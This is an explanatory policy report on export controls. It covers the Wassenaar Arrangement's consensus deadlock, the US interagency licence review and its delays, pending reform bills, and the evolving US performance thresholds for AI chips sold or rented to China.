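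Members continued to agree on other items. They submitted 105 proposals in 2022, well above the earlier average. The table draws on the two SIPRI chapters and two Wassenaar Arrangement documents, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

| Year | New controls | Examples of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certain electric motors for submarines; supersonic flight technology | Updates on high-performance computers, lasers and satellite-navigation jammers |
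| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Updates on high-performance electronics; clarifications on sonar and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Clarifications on directed-energy weapons and some chipmaking materials |
| 2025 | None named | Updates on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and ceramic composites; removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights |

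The chair's list for 2025 has no entry for quantum computers or AI chips, and it is the only one of the four with no new controls. The chair gives only examples, so members may have added a minor control that isn't listed, but the list is consistent with SIPRI's account of vetoes that year.

The other members cannot expel Russia, because the rules have no procedure for doing so and Russia would have to agree to create one. Russia does not want to leave either, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), because it values the status of membership and the chance to veto proposals that might harm its interests. Consensus also lets Russia block new members, and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reported one such case.

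Members planned to mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary at a plenary in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair. In both 2024 and 2025, the chair issued a public statement on the last day of the plenary. No statement from the 2026 plenary had appeared by 5 December 2026, and it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place.

### Has the Arrangement failed?

Critics, many of them American researchers and former officials, argue that the Arrangement is out of date and cannot keep up with new technology. Some want to replace it, and others want to work around Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one" that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* examines. The critics' case on speed is strong, because revising the lists takes at least a year even when everyone agrees. That was slow for the computers of the 1990s, and it is slower still relative to AI chips. The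 Arrangement also cannot make members apply the lists strictly. *Revising Export Control Lists* reports that Russia and Ukraine treated the dual-use list as a reference rather than a control list.

Brockmann replies that the critics often confuse their own aim of winning a competition with rival states with the regime's aim, which is to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons anywhere. Members promised not to target any state, so it seems unfair to blame the Arrangement for failing to hold back China's chip industry.

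Wassenaar entries specify items without specifying destinations, so members could list AI chips as sensitive without agreeing on anything about China. The United States could then refuse licences for China on its own authority. The Arrangement's purposes would permit such an entry, but members must adopt it by consensus, so it is unlikely while Russia objects.

The defenders have better evidence on the existing lists. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, calls them "not only a global standard but a public good". In *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech to the members of the Arms Trade Treaty, he says that any country can use the lists free of charge, and that the Arrangement has published 25 guides to good practice and holds regular talks with 45 non-member countries. Molnár has an institution to defend, but his claim about the lists is easy to check. EU law incorporates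 them, and even China has taken some of its drone controls from them. Shared lists also help companies that export from several countries, because those countries describe a product such as a laser in the same terms.

The Experts Group also remains useful when the plenary fails to agree. Members had already proposed and discussed in Vienna most of the items that several states and the EU have since controlled on their own, so governments could start from a shared technical text. Without a formal listing, however, they lose the exchange of information, because the duty to report refused licences covers only items on the Wassenaar list. If Japan refuses to sell a quantum computer that only national lists cover, the Arrangement does not oblige it to tell anyone. Countries that copy the Wassenaar list also miss these items unless they adopt them separately.

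On this evidence, the Arrangement still works for maintaining controls that members have already accepted. It has not produced a common control on quantum computers or AI chips, and the governments that want one have sought it outside the Arrangement. SIPRI is more favourable, judging that the regimes with Russian members could still "function effectively" despite their trouble with new categories. That judgment is fair for exporters of lasers and sonar, but less so for a government that wants other suppliers to match its controls on AI hardware.

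### Would Chinese membership help?

China has "never actually applied" to join the Arrangement, a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post. It held five rounds of talks with the Arrangement in the 2000s, the last in 2008, and it attends briefings on the lists. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it, which may have discouraged it from applying to Wassenaar. In a 2015 study, the organisation Saferworld considered a Wassenaar application unlikely until the Missile Technology Control Regime admitted China.

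Members have long disagreed about whether to admit China. William Reinsch, then the senior US official for export controls, told the Senate in 2000 that some members did not regard China as a target and wanted it to join. He said the group's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat". The United States wanted China to improve its own controls first. Any one of the 42 members can still block an application, and according to one newspaper, strong opposition to Chinese membership is likely from the United States and Japan.

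The argument for admitting China is that it now makes many of the items on the list, so a buyer whom a European government refuses may find a Chinese seller. As a member, China would have to control every listed item and report its refusals. The Vienna source said that members also want strong controls in non-member countries, so that their own exporters do not lose sales to less careful rivals.

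But if China joined, the consensus rule would let it block new list entries, as Russia can. The reporting rules cover only exports to non-members, so other members would also no longer have to tell one another when they refused to sell China something, which is the information several of them most want. Membership would not entitle China to the goods, however. Each government could still refuse licences, as Western members do for Russia.

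China, which is not a member of the Arrangement, has meanwhile criticized the export control regimes. In 2022 its foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn them into a new CoCom. China has also backed a series of UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, which express concern about "undue" restrictions on trade. According to SIPRI, many governments regard the resolutions as a criticism of the regimes.

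China's industry may affect the lists more than its diplomacy does. When members decide whether to list an item, they consider, among other things, whether buyers can get it from a non-member such as China. Each time Chinese companies learn to make and sell a listed product, members have a reason to remove it from the list, and exporters losing business to those companies have a reason to request its removal.

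## How the United States reviews an export licence

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on what to control, but each government decides which sales to allow. In the United States, BIS decides together with the Defense, Energy and State departments. None of them can veto a sale the way each CoCom member could, so a 1995 order by President Clinton sets out who settles disagreements and gives officials 90 days in all. BIS took 38 days on average in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Some exporters report waiting more than a year.

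### From application to decision

The Texan company that wants to sell a server with eight AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 90 days start when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. The bureau's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* allows nine days for a first check, in which BIS checks whether the company has classified the server correctly and asks for any missing documents. BIS can then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because the sale needs no licence, or refer it to the other three departments.

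Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. The State Department chairs specialist groups that advise on missile, nuclear, chemical and biological cases. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If a department sends nothing by the deadline, BIS assumes that it has no objection. When all the departments agree, BIS can close the case by day 39. Otherwise the application goes to the Operating Committee, and any department that disagrees with the result can appeal.

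| Stage | Who decides | How | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | Alone | 9 | 9 |
| Review by departments | Defense, Energy and State | Each makes its own recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Alone, after considering the recommendations | 14, then 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 74 |
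| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of the same four departments | Majority vote | 11, then 5 to appeal | 90 |
| President | The President | Alone | No limit | |

*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995) also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which later became part of the State Department. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part at all three levels below the President but have no vote.

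Commerce has an advantage in the Operating Committee that it loses on appeal. If Defense alone opposes the Malaysian sale, the chair can still approve it, and Defense then has five days to submit a written appeal from a Senate-confirmed official. Defense would probably lose by three votes to one at both higher levels, after which only the Secretary of Defense could take the case to the President. If Commerce alone supports the sale, the chair can still approve it, but the other three departments can overturn the decision on appeal by three votes to one. For some jet engine technology, communications satellites and emerging technology, Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Operating Committee decide by majority vote, which removes Commerce's advantage.

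A case can take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule, because officials do not count time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. They can also pause the count while they check the buyer abroad, consult another government or ask it for assurances about how the buyer will use the item.

The 90-day limit comes from Clinton's order and BIS's own regulation, although BIS and exporters often call it statutory. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress required "expeditious" decisions and told BIS to keep applicants informed. The act's only figure is a non-binding suggestion that BIS should generally decide within 30 days. A company that has waited a year has little recourse in court, because Clinton's order creates no enforceable rights and the act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary law on administrative procedure and judicial review.

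### The committee that runs the Entity List

A separate group, the End-User Review Committee, decides which foreign organisations go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a change to the list. Members must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless they all agree to wait. Adding an entry requires a majority vote, while removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote.

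Suppose Defense proposes to list a Chinese cloud company that it suspects of working for the army. If Energy and State agree, the company goes on the list even if Commerce objects. Two years later, the company sells the business that prompted the listing and asks to be taken off. Any one department can block the removal in the committee. Another department could appeal to the same higher bodies that hear licence disputes, where a majority is enough, but the company has no right of appeal.

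The same committee maintains a list of validated end-users, trusted foreign buyers that can receive certain items without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* reverses the voting rule for this list, so approving a buyer takes a unanimous vote and removing one takes a majority. Both voting rules therefore make it easier to tighten a control than to relax it. The National Academies panel of 1987 wanted the opposite for CoCom's lists.

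The number of additions has varied widely. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted 185 in 2013 and 465 in 2023, and BIS added 142 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In a late July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody since 9 October 2025. She cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off adding more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, and asked whether the committee that decides on additions still met regularly. The 30-day deadline does little to prevent such a pause, because it starts only when the committee's chair, a Commerce official, circulates a proposal.

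### How long reviews take

According to official figures, BIS is handling fewer applications and taking longer over each. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, gives the average processing time for fiscal year 2023, when BIS approved 85 per cent of applications. GAO reports the number of applications processed that year, and BIS's annual report covers 2025.

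| | Fiscal year 2023 | Calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Processed per day | 104 | 84 |
| Average time | 38 days | 62 days |
| Estimated cases in progress | About 4,000 | About 5,200 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. A hospital that discharges ten patients a day, each after a five-day stay, has about 50 patients at any time. By the same reasoning, BIS had about 30 per cent more cases in progress in 2025 than in 2023, even though it completed fewer.

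This estimate misses the applications that matter most to the companies complaining. BIS calculates its average from finished applications, so a case that has waited 400 days does not affect the figure until it is decided. An office might receive 100 applications a day, decide 90 of them in 30 days each and set the other ten aside. It would report an average of 30 days, and the calculation would give 2,700 cases in progress. After a year, it would also have 3,650 undecided applications that the estimate leaves out. If a new manager then cleared that backlog, the reported average would rise even though the service had improved.

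BIS does not regularly publish the number of pending cases, but two claims in the Bloomberg report allow a rough guess. People familiar with the data said that BIS processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025, while a person familiar with the bureau's operations said that applications fell by 15 per cent. If both are right, and BIS kept pace with applications in 2024, it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it processed. Both figures come from anonymous sources, so this only indicates how large the backlog could be.

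### What exporters report

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* tried to measure licensing delays by surveying companies. Three trade associations for the chip and technology industries distributed the questionnaire between January and March 2026, with a request for one response per company. CSIS recorded 41 responses, of which 31 went beyond the opening questions. Nearly all came from large firms, and about two-thirds came from the semiconductor industry.

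Of the companies that gave an average review time, 56 per cent reported more than 180 days and 33 per cent reported 300 days or more. Only 22 per cent were within the 90-day limit. These shares seem to correspond to about 15, nine and six companies out of 27. Firms that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others, though there were only seven of these. More than half of respondents said they had lost business because of delays. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where an application stood.

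CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer the survey, that nobody could verify their figures, and that the questions did not separate sales to allies from sales to China. The official average also includes firearms and fracking equipment, while most of the surveyed firms make products under some of the strictest controls, so the survey and the 62-day average can both be accurate. The survey is good evidence that some large companies wait several times longer than the average, but it does not show how common such waits are across all applications.

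A second survey, also with 31 respondents, comes from the US-China Business Council, an interested party that represents American companies doing business with China. In *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, Zheng reports for the council that in July 2026 two-thirds of companies had licences pending for at least three months and 31 per cent for one to two years. Companies should know how long their own applications have been waiting, and the official average leaves these cases out. Other results deserve more caution. For instance, 82 per cent of companies said that their pending licences covered items with comparable foreign alternatives, but a company that wants to sell to China has a strong incentive to think so. A survey of exporters also cannot establish the council's conclusion that the delays bring "no strategic gain".

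The delays also seem to affect sales to US allies. Licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data that the Semiconductor Industry Association compiled from its members and Bloomberg reported. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said chip sales to allies need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day average covers a small group of unusually difficult cases.

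### Why reviews slowed down

BIS denies that it has a problem. Its annual report calls its licensing "expeditious" and notes that its 62-day average is well within the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown late in the year. It also says that the average was 60 days in 2024. If that is correct, nearly all of the increase since 2023 came before President Trump returned to office, so neither the shutdown nor his appointees can explain that part. This is the strongest point in the bureau's favour, but the 2024 figure was published by the current leadership about its predecessors. In July 2026, Warren was still asking for the separate annual report on 2024.

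BIS also says that it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications. It reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, mostly the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. These numbers show a stricter policy, but BIS can be strict without delaying decisions. Officials can refuse a sale within 90 days, and the company can then look for another customer.

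The Bloomberg investigation, which drew on more than 20 anonymous sources, blames the bureau's leaders. Soon after the new administration took office, managers told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause was in effect in March 2025. Since then, according to several of the sources, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. His predecessors rarely reviewed individual cases, and the rules give him a role only in appeals. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause. The person familiar with the bureau's operations said that tighter control from the top had not caused a backlog.

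The CSIS survey supports the critics on one detail. Several companies said their applications, mainly for China, appeared to be stuck at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The companies could only infer this from outside and may have been repeating what others in the industry said. But if they are right, the longest waits begin after the four departments have finished their review, so speeding up that review would not shorten them.

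BIS also has too few people for its workload. GAO found that the part of the bureau that handles licensing and rulemaking had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023, which increased the annual number per post from about 114 to 174. Congress roughly doubled the bureau's budget over the period, but most of the new posts went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign equipment, and most of the rest went to enforcement.

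Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing and rulemaking staff had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Staff numbers across the whole bureau fell by 101, or 19 per cent. The person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs, and said that BIS aimed to hire 100 people by July. By the middle of the year, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) saw signs that BIS was becoming more active again, at least in writing rules.

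### Problems inside the review

GAO's 2025 study looked at whether the departments had what they needed to review applications properly. Its auditors worked from February 2024 to June 2025, so the study mostly describes the system before the departures. They analysed budgets, staffing and workload, read the departments' written procedures and interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They did not measure how long reviews took or check whether decisions were right.

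They found that reviewers often lacked information that BIS already had. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one that Defense runs. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third site, which only a few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials said they sometimes did not know a report on a buyer existed. To get around this, reviewers sometimes recommend refusing an application they might well approve, because the dispute then goes to the Operating Committee and BIS has to share more of what it knows. This creates extra disputes and lengthens reviews.

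The departments also disagreed about licence conditions. Defense said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. It found this out by chance while looking up old cases as precedents. BIS said that it had imposed the conditions in two of the cases, and that in the other five they repeated promises the exporter had already made or had nothing to do with the sale. GAO did not rule on each case, and seven licences picked out by Defense are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, a department that agrees to a sale because of a condition needs to know that the licence will include it.

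GAO recommended that BIS make a new long-term staffing plan, since its last one was from 2016. It also asked BIS to give reviewers access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce accepted all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond to them any further.

### Comparing the remedies

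The best remedy depends on where applications get stuck. If BIS has too many cases for its staff, it needs more people or fewer applications. The law forbids it to charge fees for licences, so Congress would have to pay for new licensing officers. Congress gave BIS 23 per cent more money for fiscal year 2026 but reserved most of the increase for enforcement. A staffing plan would at least show how many licensing officers the bureau needs and in which fields. CSIS respondents complained that too few officers understood semiconductors.

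Licence exceptions would reduce the number of applications. BIS approves most applications, so it could probably exempt some low-risk sales and spend the time on harder cases. But the government could no longer check the buyer beforehand or add conditions to a particular exempted sale. Clinton's order already provides a more cautious option, which is for a department to tell BIS that it does not want to see certain types of application. These sales would still need a licence, but one office would review them instead of four.

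Exceptions would also make BIS's performance look worse. Suppose an exception had removed 10,000 easy cases that took 30 days each from the 2025 total. The average for the remaining 20,500 would have been about 78 days instead of 62, although nobody would have waited any longer.

If reviewers cannot see the same information, shared data systems are the obvious answer. BIS told GAO that a single portal for classified documents would help, and it requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its technology. That is a small sum compared with the billions of dollars in exports that companies say are waiting. One difficulty is that no department is responsible for the whole problem. BIS considers Defense responsible for improving the classified system, while Defense points out that BIS does not use that system as its main record.

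*The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2012) describes the Obama administration's more ambitious plan to create a single control list, licensing agency, computer system and centre for coordinating enforcement. Officials moved many less sensitive military items from the State Department's list to Commerce's, but merging the licensing offices required a new law, which Congress never passed.

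With a single agency, exporters would not have to work out which department licenses their product, and staff could all use the same files. The agency could also settle disagreements without sending them through three committees. The objection is that officials with different priorities now examine the same sale. Defense may notice a military use that a trade official would miss, and it can appeal if Commerce ignores the warning. Merging the departments' roles would weaken that check. It would also not help applications that wait for one senior person's approval, and might make such waits more common.

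Congress has concentrated on deadlines, voting rules and reporting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that on 22 April 2026 members sent a group of licensing bills to the full House, most of them with almost no opposition:

| Bill | Main change | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8289 | Deadlines and quarterly reports on licensing | 44–0 |
| H.R. 7962 | Majority votes in the Operating Committee | 44–0 |
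| H.R. 8169 | Faster votes on the Entity List | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8284 | Published standards for refusals; regular meetings with outside experts | 43–1 |
| H.R. 7003 | Easier hiring of technical experts | 42–2 |
| H.R. 4920 | Modern computer systems for BIS | 39–5 |

The first of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, as introduced, says that BIS "should" decide within 90 days but sets no penalty for missing that deadline. If BIS has not decided after 120 days, it must tell the applicant why. The bill's reporting rules would change more. Every quarter, BIS would have to give Congress the average and median times for each country and type of item, along with the number of applications that had been pending for 90 days or more and the reasons. Those figures would reveal the backlog and show whether cases were waiting for other departments, for checks on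 buyers or for BIS itself. Congress has already taken a smaller step with a law that requires a yearly report on licence applications involving companies on the Entity List, described in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

H.R. 7962 would shift power away from Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains the same proposal, provides that the Operating Committee "shall" decide certain cases by majority vote, where present law has "may". It also adds cases about countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which seem to include China. Commerce could then no longer approve such a sale over the objections of the other three departments and leave them to appeal. The change might prevent some appeals, but it would not speed up applications that never reach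 the committee.

The Entity List bill before the U.S. Congress addresses the chair's control over when a proposal reaches a vote by letting any member of the End-User Review Committee submit a proposal directly and request a vote. Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* describes a Senate bill on the same subject that would require a vote within 30 days unless members unanimously postpone it. This requirement is close to the existing regulation, but a deadline in a statute would be harder for BIS to change.

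H.R. 8284, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), addresses companies' complaints about uncertainty. BIS sometimes imposes a licence requirement by writing privately to a single company. The bill would put licences that result from such letters through the normal interagency review, and would make BIS publish the factors officers weigh when they review an application under a presumption of denial. BIS would also have to meet at least every 120 days with its technical advisory committees, which include industry specialists. The US-China Business Council says BIS has reportedly stopped working with most of these committees since 2025.

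## The US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

BIS sets the performance thresholds that determine which AI chips need a licence, and chip companies then design products around them. It has rewritten these controls several times since October 2022, often because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had found a product it could still sell to China. BIS changed the controls twice in 2026, making it easier in January for Chinese companies to buy some powerful chips and harder in November for them to rent such chips abroad.

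### The October 2022 thresholds

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China if it met thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The computing threshold was 4,800, in nearly the same units as today's TPP. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table of the new entries by the law firm Arent Fox. BIS's default was to refuse licence applications.

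The second test made technical sense because companies train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, fast processors sit idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links without changing the processor. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed as its A100 but exchanged 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100.

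Skilled engineers could work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The V3 technical report describes how the engineers scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data while calculating.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the two tests a year later. It dropped the link-speed criterion, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as explaining that chips below the old thresholds had still been useful for training. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries. It took effect on 17 November 2023, and press reports at the time said updates were expected at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products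 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The main measure is now total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. The computation in AI models consists mostly of such steps. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can usually handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on a common scale. If a chip has different scores in different formats, the highest one counts.

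Nvidia's data sheet for the large-server version of the H100 gives a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. This assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not count sparsity, so the relevant speed is half that, 989.5 trillion. Data sheets count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so this speed already includes the 2 in the formula. The TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 is twice as fast but the number of bits is halved, so the TPP is the same.

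If TPP were the only test, a company could buy many small chips in place of a few large ones. BIS therefore added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the parts of the chip made with modern transistors. Chips for data centres fall into two classes, depending on both numbers:

| TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a, the stricter class |
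| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

A small chip with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.8. That puts it in the stricter class, although its TPP is only about a third of 4,800. To keep the same TPP and stay out of both classes, the designer would have to make the chip larger than 531 square millimetres. A factory gets fewer chips of that size from each wafer, so each one costs more.

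The new tests covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications to show which of its chips needed an export licence for China under each rule.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
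| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, which makes it poor for training. It is much better at running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The chip must read the model's weights to produce each new piece of text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most about 48 pieces a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and can produce at most about 57. Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory.

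In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 also needed a licence, this time citing memory and link speeds. The government relented that summer. By then BIS had tried limiting links, then computing speed and density, and finally memory, and each version of the controls left out something that mattered for AI.

### Why American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and pays TSMC to make it, and TSMC wants to ship the chips directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

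The de minimis rule would not cover this sale, because the chip has no American parts. The foreign direct product rule instead depends on how the chip was made. TSMC uses American machines to etch and inspect its wafers, and the designer probably used American design software. If such a factory makes a chip above the thresholds, the chip is subject to US rules, so TSMC needs a licence from BIS.

The Biden administration extended this rule to shipments to any country. BIS removed most of the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach, as Morrison Foerster points out. The same TSMC chip is therefore also subject to US rules if it goes to Malaysia.

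The de minimis rule matters more for finished computers. It could exempt a Taiwanese machine in which controlled American parts make up 20 per cent of the value. The November rule removes this exemption for covered American chips if the seller knows they will end up in a data centre that needs a licence for its Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even after another company has built the chips into a foreign product.

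TSMC can comply only if it knows what it is making, and a customer may lie about what a chip is for. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling chip factories to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in the stricter class unless they have specific evidence that it does not. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

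### January 2026: selling the H200 to China

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, if the US government received 25 per cent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips still need a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

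The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
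- An independent American laboratory tests the chips in the United States before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- The sale does not break the separate rules on military and other prohibited users.

Two of these conditions make it hard for Nvidia to design another chip to fit the limits, as it did with the A800 and H20. A new chip with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify, because it would not have been on sale in January 2026. A chip made only for China would also have no American sales, so the cap of half its American sales would be zero.

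The laboratory test also seems intended to let the government collect 25 per cent on chip sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports, and a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds alongside the new policy.

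The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still refuses licences by default if the chips come from a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data centre abroad. A company in Shenzhen could therefore get H200s delivered to its own city more easily than to its subsidiary in Singapore. This difference is hard to justify if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can do with the chips, since American officials could more easily inspect a data centre in Singapore than one in Shenzhen. It makes more sense if the aim is to collect the tariff and check every shipment.

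BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. A licence does not guarantee a sale, because China's government has discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia chips.

### November 2026: chips for rent

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh points out that most of this was legal, as US export controls did not cover remote use at the time.

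Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sellers need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to keep such companies from training advanced models, which could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The Bureau will judge applications case by case.

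The threshold corresponds to the following numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | About 334 |

A data centre with 758 H100s is small by industry standards, since its servers need only roughly one megawatt, but it can still do useful work. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which together have 2.7 times the threshold TPP. A company with 757 H100s, one short of the threshold, could do the same training in about five months. A run ten times as large would take it more than four years.

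A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of 20 data centres. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. To train one model on all 14,000 chips, the company would have to link the sites in something like this way, which would put it far above the threshold. But it could run copies of a trained model at the 20 sites without linking them. The rule therefore seems much better at limiting large training runs than at limiting the use of trained models.

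It also seems to miss data centres inside the United States, because a delivery within the country is not an export. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities could at least inspect these data centres.

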